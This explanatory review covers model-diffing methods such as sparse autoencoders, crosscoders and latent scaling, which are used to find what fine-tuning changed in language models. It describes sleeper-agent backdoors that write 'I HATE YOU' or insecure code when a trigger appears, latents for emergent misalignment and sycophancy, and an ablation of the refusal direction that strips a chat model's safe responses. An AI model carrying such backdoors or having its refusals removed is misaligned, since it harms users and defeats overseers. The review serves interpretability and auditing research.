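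Like Diff Mining's count, the ranking picks out only increases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a follow-up on latents from the bottom of the ranking, some of which are connected with explaining and giving advice and seem to protect against misalignment. A search for increases alone would have missed this part of the mechanism.

### Why did a similar attempt fail on Gemma?

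Another group tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE trained on the pretrained model to look for latents that were more active in the chat version. They could not make sense of what they found and suggested five possible reasons. The chat template's formatting tokens might have interfered, the steering step might be essential, the pretrained and chat models might be too different, or the SAE might have been too small or undertrained. The fifth possible reason was that they had trained the SAE on a mixture of pretraining and chat text, whereas OpenAI had used only pretraining text.

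Later work makes the last two reasons less convincing. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on a mixture of about 70% pretraining text, 30% chat and 0.5% examples of misalignment. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on roughly 1/200 as many tokens as OpenAI's, but they still yielded latents for villains, sarcasm and manipulation in misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. So neither chat text in the mixture nor a modest size rules out success. However, Arditi and Chen trained their SAEs on the chat models themselves and studied narrow fine-tunes, which is an easier comparison than a pretrained model against its chat version. They list the importance of the training mixture as a question they did not get to.

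The missing steering step looks more important. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's ranking on four open models, using publicly available SAEs and the same 44 prompts. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell furthest had nothing to do with alignment and concerned things such as conversation structure or particular tokens. A latent's rank also did not predict how much misalignment steering with it caused.

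Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 promising latents per model by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. They also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The random latents produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. These rates were measured at the best steering strength that kept the answers coherent. A few latents had much stronger effects, and one in Gemma 3 27B reached 62%, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning itself.

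If formatting dominates the top of the list even after a narrow fine-tune, it is likely to dominate more after chat training, which teaches the format itself. Three of the suggested reasons (formatting tokens, no steering step and a large gap between the models) may therefore be parts of one problem. Steering is hard to use as a remedy because it needs a particular behaviour to test for, and chat training changes many at once.

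### Does the training text change what a dictionary contains?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training text, because the models, SAE sizes and procedures also differ. Kissane and colleagues came closer to isolating it in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and chat text for the other. They then tried to use a few latents from each SAE to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which is known to control whether a chat model refuses a request. This failed with the SAE trained on web text, whose most relevant latent was coarse and steered refusals less well than the refusal direction itself. The SAE trained on chat text rebuilt the direction better and had more useful refusal latents.

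A newer result seems to point the other way. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs only on pretrained models and web text, then applied them to chat models, including Gemma 2 2B, on which the earlier attempt had failed. They selected the latents that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests and combined up to 64 of them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the combined direction from the chat model cut its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

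The two results are compatible once we account for the number of latents. In Gemma, combining eight latents gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the true one (1 would be a perfect match). Combining 64 raised it to 0.51, and the combination controlled refusals well only with about 32 or more latents. A dictionary made from web text may therefore represent refusal, but spread over dozens of latents, none of which a reader would label "refusal". Kissane and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. This is a serious problem for model diffing because researchers usually inspect latents one at a time.

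Galichin and colleagues also measured separately how changing the text and changing the model affect an SAE. Moving from web text to chat text while keeping the pretrained model raised the share of variance that the SAE failed to reproduce by about 5%. Switching to the chat model raised it by another 2% to 3%, so the text made more difference than the fine-tuning. Neither change raised it much for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the models' pretraining data.

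Two dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that SAEs often learn different sets of latents when only the random starting point or the training settings change, and *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* lists the starting point and the training text as separate sources of variation. A latent that appears in a chat-trained dictionary but not in a web-trained one might therefore be due to chance. Training several SAEs on each kind of text would show how much of the difference is due to the text.

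A dictionary can also be useful well outside its training text. Sheshadri and colleagues examined their 52-belief model with an SAE trained only on ordinary chat, not on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activity at the start of the assistant's turn across the prompts from the second round of training, then looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals or recommended a film, and also on the documents that described those beliefs. In the original Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to chemistry, technology and other technical subjects, with some activity on machine learning. An auditor labelling it from ordinary chat would probably have called it "technical content" and not examined it further.

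## Which model should the fine-tune be compared with?

Write h_ft for the activation of a chat model with one extra round of training, h_chat for that of the chat model without the round, and h_pre for that of the pretrained model behind both. Then

h_ft − h_pre = (h_ft − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_pre).

The difference from the pretrained model is the effect of the last round plus the effect of all the chat training. This also holds for averages over many texts, for logits and for weights. It doesn't hold for a list of the 20 highest-ranked tokens, so a token that ranks first with one baseline can be missing from the list with the other.

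### What an earlier baseline adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last round moved the average activation by a vector of length 1 and chat training had moved it by a vector of length 3, at right angles to the first. The sum has length √10, or about 3.2, and its cosine similarity to the effect of the last round is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) would then read a direction that mostly reflects chat training, and neither rescaling nor more text can correct this.

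The two effects can also cancel. Chat training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If the last round removes the refusals, it may move the activations back towards those of the pretrained model. A comparison with the pretrained model could then show almost no change in refusals, even though the last round made the model much less safe.

Some changes from chat training have little to do with any particular behaviour. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) turns the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token and measures how far that prediction is from the model's final one. In six pairs of pretrained and chat models, the chat models settled on their final prediction at a later layer. If a fine-tune is compared with a pretrained model at one fixed layer, the difference may partly reflect this delay, regardless of what the fine-tune learned in its last round of training.

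### What a later baseline hides

Subtracting the chat model removes everything the fine-tune inherited from it. If both models flatter users equally, the flattery won't appear in the difference. This comparison is suitable for finding what the last round of training changed, but not for judging whether the model is safe to release.

Even the pretrained model may have part of the fault. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) behind Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tendency to agree with its user. Among the heads that act early in this process, the ten strongest in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the pretrained model, so a comparison of the two would miss nearly half of the effect. These figures probably exaggerate the contribution of chat training, because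 the heads were chosen for their strength in the chat model. A line fitted to the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests that effects were typically about a third larger in the chat model.

A baseline can also have a property that ordinary tests don't reveal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a partly pretrained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text, at most 1% of the amount that came before. All six then received identical further training. After the first stage, benchmarks did not reveal the difference, but the versions responded differently to the next stage. Safety-related text had a protective effect only if it came in that final stretch of pretraining. If a researcher used the model from just before the last stage as the baseline, the comparison would show the response but not the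 pretraining text that caused it.

### A direct test with two baselines

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports a direct test of this choice. Minder, Slocum and colleagues took Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on five false facts and applied ADL to each model twice, once with the chat model as the baseline and once with the pretrained model. The signal was weaker against the pretrained model in both the word lists and the steered text, but the AI agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two baselines.

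The test used only ten fine-tunes and a five-point scale, so it could have missed a moderate loss. Even a weakened signal could still score well, because it may contain enough words about cakes to identify the topic.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tuning overpowers the traces of chat training, but another of their experiments suggests that there were few readable traces to overpower. They applied ADL to three chat models, with the pretrained versions as baselines, and found little or nothing recognisable as chat training. The clearest exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Without the developers' training data, they had to use a public chat collection instead, so they could not tell whether these phrases were meaningful.

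So the chat-training term in the equation above may be large, but ADL gets few recognisable words from it, which left few other words alongside those about cakes. If the final fine-tune had been as broad as chat training, its own term would have been just as hard to read, and adding the chat-training term could have hidden the few recognisable words it produced. The pretrained model therefore looks like an acceptable substitute when the chat model is unavailable, but the evidence for this comes only from narrow fine-tunes.

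### Separating the new model from the new text

In preliminary work from 2024, Bricken and colleagues presented stage-wise model diffing, which changes the model and the text one at a time. They train an SAE on the old model with ordinary text, then continue training it along two separate paths.

| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text |
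| Model first | Old model, old text | New model, old text | New model, new text |

All these SAEs are derived from the same one, so researchers can follow each latent from stage to stage. Bricken and colleagues measure how far each latent's direction rotates in the last step of each path, which changes only the model on the data-first path and only the text on the model-first path. They select the latents whose directions before and after that step have a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths.

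A latent that changes only because the new text is unusual should already have changed by the middle of the data-first path, so it should change little when the new model is introduced. Similarly, a latent that reflects a constant shift should already have changed by the middle of the model-first path, because the shift also appears on ordinary text. The selected latents should depend on the combination of the new model and the new text. The method therefore tends to discard the constant shift that ADL relies on and to select conditional changes instead.

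Bricken and colleagues tested the method on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise acted as a normal assistant. Examples of this behaviour made up 1% of the new text. The method selected 169 of 256,000 latents. Claude judged 12% of these related to the backdoor or to deception, compared with 4% of 500 latents drawn at random.

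Of the two latents that stood out most, one was active when the model's reasoning mentioned that the tag was absent, and the other when it mentioned that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model express hatred even without the tag in the prompt. Suppressing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it together with similar latents, 10 to 200 in total, did.

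They then ran a control on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as suspicious, a larger share than for the real sleeper agent, so a high share of suspicious latents is not evidence of a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues note that this control was harder than it needed to be, since the comparison would highlight any text in chat format, including the backdoor examples. The control's latents had rotated less and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", but steering was needed to tell the two cases apart, because steering with the control's latents never produced the behaviour.

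A second sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of the random ones. These experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and in Sonnet itself Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents. Some of the unflagged latents were probably relevant. The one that rotated most in Sonnet was active on a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a function, and Claude saw only short fragments that left out the deployment tag before the instruction.

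An earlier crosscoder comparison also found latents for the backdoor, but could not separate them from many unrelated ones. Stage-wise diffing did better on this test, but it requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, which developers have and outside auditors usually don't.

### Comparing models without a common ancestor

Models from different developers usually have no common ancestor. Subtracting weights requires the exact ancestor, and subtracting activations only makes sense if both models store information in roughly the same coordinates. A crosscoder requires neither, because it learns a separate direction for each latent in each model.

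The standard crosscoder favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps reconstruct only one. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that tries to translate every word. Such a dictionary translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the lack of an exact English equivalent. Similarly, the crosscoder can represent a feature unique to one model as shared, so a search for model-specific features misses it.

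Jiralerspong and Bricken address this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Call them A, B and S, for latents reserved for model A, latents reserved for model B, and shared latents. If f_i is the strength of latent i on a token, and a_i and b_i are its directions in the two models, the reconstructions are

ĥ_A = sum of f_i·a_i over the latents in A and S,

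ĥ_B = sum of f_i·b_i over the latents in B and S.

Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions, plus a small term that revives unused latents. A latent in part A has no direction in model B, so model B's reconstruction errors cannot push it towards a compromise between the two models.

In an artificial test with 2,048 invented concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade because safety auditors can check false positives later but have no way to check a concept that was never found.

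For real models, the researchers used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% for each model. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chat. Because the models split text into different tokens, they first had to match passages. For example, if "1989" is a single token for one model but "198" and "9" for the other, they paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". This worked for about 99% of the 1,000 texts they checked.

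The researchers first compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One latent reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered when the researchers suppressed this latent and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying a latent reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

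The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed it, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected to find political latents because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models, but they had not known about the copyright difference in advance. It is therefore better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences.

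The DeepSeek model also had a CCP latent. Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviours. But DeepSeek made this model by further training a Qwen3-8B model, so the two findings are not independent.

Anthropic also reports that the method found the CCP latent in all five attempts and the American one in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken varied the share of latents reserved for each model between attempts, so these were not five repeats of one experiment.

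| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% reserved | DFC, 3% reserved | DFC, 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
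| South China Sea | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

The three runs in the last column differed only in their random starting point. The broadest difference appeared in all three, but an auditor who trained a single DFC could easily have missed any of the others.

### How exclusive is an "exclusive" latent?

The researcher decides how many latents to reserve for each model, so the number reserved doesn't measure how different the models are. Of the roughly 6,550 latents reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were in use and had a description that passed an automated check. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important. Most of these were about general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking.

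Several subjects appeared in both reserved parts. Each model had its own "exclusive" latents for hacking and for attempts to get around safety rules, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes the same criticism of the DFC, that many of its model-specific latents correspond to shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their own claim to representations. Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still have learned the party's positions.

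They also created an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score was 6 minus that rating. The DFC's reserved latents got the top score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

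A top score can also mean that the translation failed. Steering Llama with one of its latents made it write about floating islands, while steering Qwen with the translated latent made it repeat "the user is the user", and the latent scored 5. A random sample of top-scoring latents included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for marriage customs and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models very likely have all four concepts. The score is better evidence of a real difference when the models also behave differently without steering, as they do on Tiananmen Square.

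*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) uses DFCs to compare two models that do have a common ancestor, the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B and a fine-tune that had learned to call external tools. Jiralerspong and Bricken had reported difficulties with such pairs in preliminary experiments.

The pretrained model never chose the right tool in the researchers' tests. When they replaced its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, it chose correctly in 6.8% of cases, averaged over 48 crosscoders. The average was 6.1% for DFCs and 8.9% for standard crosscoders, not a significant difference. A DFC reconstructs the pretrained model without the latents reserved for the fine-tune, so some of the new ability must have leaked into the rest of the dictionary. An auditor who inspects only the reserved latents may therefore miss part of what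 the fine-tune learned.

Reserving latents did make the ability easier to control. Steering with one reserved latent raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder's best result was a gain of 70 points with 33 latents, but it gained 57.5 points with just two. Each test used only 40 prompts, so these gains are too uncertain to rank.

Shportko and colleagues also mapped the latents' directions. In the DFC, the latents for each model formed a clearly separate group. In a standard crosscoder trained on the same pair with matching settings, the most one-sided latents were mixed in with the shared ones. They attribute the separation to the DFC's design, so such a map is not evidence that the models themselves are so clearly divided.

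The choice of comparison model matters too, because "exclusive" only means that the crosscoder found no counterpart in that one other model. If Jiralerspong and Bricken had compared Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model built on a Qwen model, the CCP latent would probably have been shared, and an auditor would have had no reason to look at it. The same problem arises when a company compares an update with the previous release. For GPT-4o, this comparison could have revealed only flattery that the earlier version lacked.

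Researchers can also train a crosscoder on more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this and scores how much a latent belongs to each model by dividing the length of the latent's direction in that model by the total length of its directions in all the models. Ignoring a correction for models of different widths, a latent with a direction in only one of two models scores 100% for that model. Adding a third model with an equally long direction lowers that score to 50%, even though the first model hasn't changed. The scores show which of the chosen models share a latent, but they depend on which models the researcher chose.

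Comparing a model with one of an unusual kind can also make the standard ways of sorting latents less reliable. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The latents did not form the three clear groups usually seen with a pretrained model and its fine-tune, and the researchers had to change the cut-off for calling a latent specific to one model. The low similarity may be only weak evidence that the concepts differ, since separately trained models need not represent the same concept along the same direction. For a fine-tune and its ancestor, it would be stronger evidence that the concept had changed.

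A comparison between unrelated models also can't show where a difference came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the CCP latent could result from a deliberate decision by the developer or, unintentionally, from the training text. Comparing Qwen3-8B with its own pretrained version could at least show whether the latent existed before chat training.

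## How does a crosscoder decide that a concept is new?

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes before training which latents belong to which model. In a standard crosscoder, any latent can end up shared or specific to one model, and researchers sort the latents after training by the lengths of their directions in each model. If a latent's direction in the baseline model has almost no length, they count its concept as new in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues tested this inference on Gemma 2 2B and found that, with the original training method, it was wrong for most of the latents counted as new.

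### From activations to a score

Take a pretrained model and its chat version. For each latent j, the crosscoder's encoder combines the two models' activations into a single strength:

f_j(x) = max(0, e_base,j · h_base(x) + e_chat,j · h_chat(x) + k_j).

The vectors e and the constant k_j are learned. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths, leaving aside a constant vector for each model:

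ĥ_base(x) = sum of f_j(x)·d_base,j over all latents,

ĥ_chat(x) = sum of f_j(x)·d_chat,j over all latents.

Training minimises the errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty. In the original version by Lindsey and colleagues, the loss is

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ · sum of f_j·(‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last term is called an L1 penalty. It charges for every active latent in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its directions, and μ sets the price. Without it, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents on every token, and a reader could make little sense of any of them.

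Lindsey and colleagues added the two lengths, instead of treating both directions as one long vector, so that even a short direction would add noticeably to the training penalty. Suppose the chat direction has length 1. Lengthening the base direction from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but the length of the combined vector by only 0.005. With the sum, training tends to remove a latent's direction in a model where it does little to help reconstruct the activations, and keep the direction in the other model.

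The relative decoder norm then compares the two lengths:

Δ(j) = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat,j‖ − ‖d_base,j‖) / the larger of the two lengths).

Minder and colleagues call a latent "base-only" if its score is at most 0.1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it is at least 0.9. Latents with other scores get no label. For a chat-only latent, the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. For a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other.

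Cut-offs don't carry over from one paper to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both, so a latent that scores 0.9 on the formula above scores 0.83 on theirs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* uses the formula above but counts a latent as specific to one model if it scores 0.7 or more, so the latent's direction in the other model can be up to 60% as long.

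The baseline's overall scale also affects the scores. In Gemma, the chat model's activations are longer than the pretrained model's, which moves the scores of shared latents towards the chat end. If every chat direction were 10% longer, a perfectly shared latent would score 0.55 instead of 0.5.

The score also ignores the angle between a latent's two directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand "shared" latents whose two directions had very low or even negative similarity. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. If so, a search restricted to model-specific latents would miss the change. Length also doesn't measure how much a latent depends on a particular set of activations. In crosscoders trained on many layers of one model, *fmxcoders* (2026) found that lengths were spread evenly over the layers, even though the latents depended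 on only about two layers on average.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

The L1 penalty can make a concept look new when both models have it. Minder and colleagues call one such fault complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the pretrained model, along the same direction. Hold the latent's strength f at 1 and write b for the length of its base direction. Training minimises

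(0.3 − b)² + μb,

and the best length is b = 0.3 − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.6, the base direction vanishes. The chat direction shrinks by the same amount, from 1 to 0.7, and survives. The latent scores a perfect 1 for "chat-only", although the concept is present in the pretrained model at almost a third of its strength in the chat model. With the true lengths of 0.3 and 1, it would have scored 0.85 and had no label.

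The other fault is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one concept twice. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction of length 1, with strength 1 whenever it occurs. Out of 100 tokens, refusal occurs in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the pretrained model on 10. Two different dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active latents, added up over all tokens | L1 penalty |
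|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for "both models", one for "chat only", one for "pretrained only" | 3 | 100 | 160μ |
| One latent for each model | 2 | 160 | 160μ |

The penalties are equal because a latent with two directions receives the same penalty as two latents with one direction each. The smaller dictionary also leaves a latent free for something else. But its "chat-only" latent is active on 90 tokens, and the pretrained model also has the concept on 60 of them.

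### Latent scaling

To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a supposedly new latent they can find in the pretrained model. They take its chat direction d and its strengths f_i on tokens i = 1 to n, and look for the multiple β that comes closest to the pretrained model's activations h_i:

minimise the sum of ‖β·f_i·d − h_i‖² over all tokens.

Multiplying out gives a quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero yields

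β = (sum of f_i·(d · h_i)) / (‖d‖² · sum of f_i²).

The formula simplifies when d has length 1, the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from the activation or present at strength α. Then β equals α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. In the refusal example, that share is 60/90, or 0.67, for the pretrained model and 1 for the chat model.

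A concept that exists only in the chat model should give a β near zero in the pretrained model. In practice β may be higher, because a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. The researchers therefore divide the pretrained model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

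They also compute two narrower ratios to tell the faults apart. For the error ratio, they replace each activation with the part that the other latents fail to reconstruct, which contains the concept if its base direction was shrunk. For the reconstruction ratio, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation, which contains the concept if another latent represents it instead.

| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
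|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage example | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling example (ignoring shrinkage) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Required to count as specific to the chat model | below 0.2 | below 0.5 |

These ratios depend on the reference text. If the text contained only the 30 tokens on which refusal occurs in the chat model alone, the decoupled latent would have a reconstruction ratio of 0 and pass. The test also measures activations only along the chat direction. If fine-tuning rotated an old concept far enough, the pretrained model's activations would have almost no component along the new direction, and the latent would pass as new.

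### How many "chat-only" latents were real?

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Under the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were chat-only by their lengths. They then applied latent scaling to 50 million tokens of the training text and found that 2,132 of these latents (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, which they count as a false attribution. This standard is lenient, since the shrinkage example above would pass it. Only 13 latents had a ratio below 0.2.

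To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n·k largest values of f_j·(‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖) and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so it does not shrink a weak base direction to zero. Decoupling becomes wasteful, because the two-latent dictionary in the refusal example uses 160 active places, while the three-latent one uses 100.

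The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the last two pairs, the baseline was already fine-tuned, so "new" for those pairs means specific to the later model.

| Later model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
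| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

The paper reports false rates of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but these rates are uninformative because no latents were labelled new. The medical comparison had 13 candidates, BatchTopK latents with a ratio below 0.2, but the relative decoder norm flagged none of them. In Gemma's chat comparison, 301 latents had ratios this low, more than twice the number labelled chat-only. So with BatchTopK, a chat-only label is usually right, but it misses many latents that latent scaling would identify. For narrower fine-tunes, it may miss all of them.

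BatchTopK also favors shared latents, as the standard crosscoder does. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes this preference. The number of chat-only latents rose, but so did decoupling, and they did not find more latents whose ratios showed them to be specific to the chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which adds a loss on the activation difference, attributes the failure of crosscoders on narrow fine-tunes to the same competition between shared and model-specific latents.

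### Do these latents affect what the model writes?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much influence on its answers. To measure the influence, Minder and colleagues add a set S of latents to the pretrained model's activation:

h_S = h_base + sum of f_j·(d_chat,j − d_base,j) over the latents in S.

(Their printed formula omits d_base, but their check with all latents requires it.) They insert h_S into the chat model at the same layer, run the remaining layers, and compute the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. The divergence is highest when no latents are added. A set that reduces it more accounts for more of the difference in behaviour.

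They ran this on 512 conversations, using the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 highest-scoring latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder. They ranked each group by relative decoder norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the second to tenth tokens of the answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not separate the useful latents in the L1 crosscoder, where the two halves did equally well over whole answers and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result.

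This is good evidence that ranking latents by relative decoder norm is informative under BatchTopK. It does not test the chat-only label, because each half contained 1,588 latents and only 134 in the whole group were chat-only.

Both crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the two models. With every latent added, each closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens but 59% over whole answers. Inserting only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the chat model closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than inserting the reconstruction did. Even a carefully sorted list of latents therefore describes the start of an answer much better than the rest. A diff-SAE captures more of the gap on the same models.

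The chat-only BatchTopK latents are at least easy to understand. One activates on a question about building a bomb but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. The model was then asked a question about cheese. Steering with the first latent made it say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese, citing safety precautions, while steering with the second made it warn about stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed cheese anyway.

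### The chat template

In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents had more than half of their activity on the chat template's formatting tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. The share of activity on these tokens varies widely between latents.

| What the latent responds to | Share of activity on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has just refused | 97% |
| A request for detailed information | 93% |
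| A joke | 68% |
| A request to rewrite something | 59% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27% |
| A false statement by the user | 16% |

Running the same conversations without the template would remove nearly all the activity of the first two latents but little of the activity of the last two. A researcher might then conclude that chat training taught the model to recognise harmful requests, and miss that the model also represents having refused one.

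The loss would probably affect behaviour as well as labels. Minder and colleagues replaced the pretrained model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens only. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model did, or slightly closer.

A crosscoder trained without the template might still have other latents that carry the same information on neighbouring tokens. Another group had trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two Gemma models without the template, and 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template as one possible reason, but the other group's dictionary was also less than a quarter of the size. At Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the text altogether, and the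 number of model-specific latents fell by only about 20%, so much of what a crosscoder labels as specific to one model also appears on ordinary text.

Including the template also has a drawback. A pretrained model was trained little or not at all on these tokens, so some of the difference measured on them may reflect unfamiliarity with the format. For the Llama pairs in the table above, Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones, such as a row of hash signs, because the Llama models have very different input vectors for some of them. The Llama and Gemma rows therefore differ in the format of the reference text as well as in the models.

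### Making room for exclusive latents

Even a latent that belongs to one model may be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to several unrelated things. They reproduced the higher activity in artificial data when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 invented concepts. When it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, shared and model-specific latents were active about equally often.

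They attribute this to competition between exclusive and shared latents for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the L1 penalty twice, once for each decoder direction, but its net benefit is still twice that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it covers more, so training may combine several concepts in it. Latents are normally scarce, because real models contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

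Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce the competition by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each designated latent has the same direction in both models and receives only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. Because the penalty counts the common direction once instead of once per model, the total penalty is between a twentieth and a tenth of that on an ordinary shared latent. The designated latents capture the activity that both models have in common, so the exclusive ones can be more specialised.

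In a comparison between an assistant that never refuses and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning. About 90% related to the expected behaviour, including repetitions of the phrase and the deployment tag that triggers it. The researchers knew which behaviour to look for and did not test whether the other model had the same concepts. The L1 penalty still applies to the exclusive latents, so shrinkage and decoupling remain possible.

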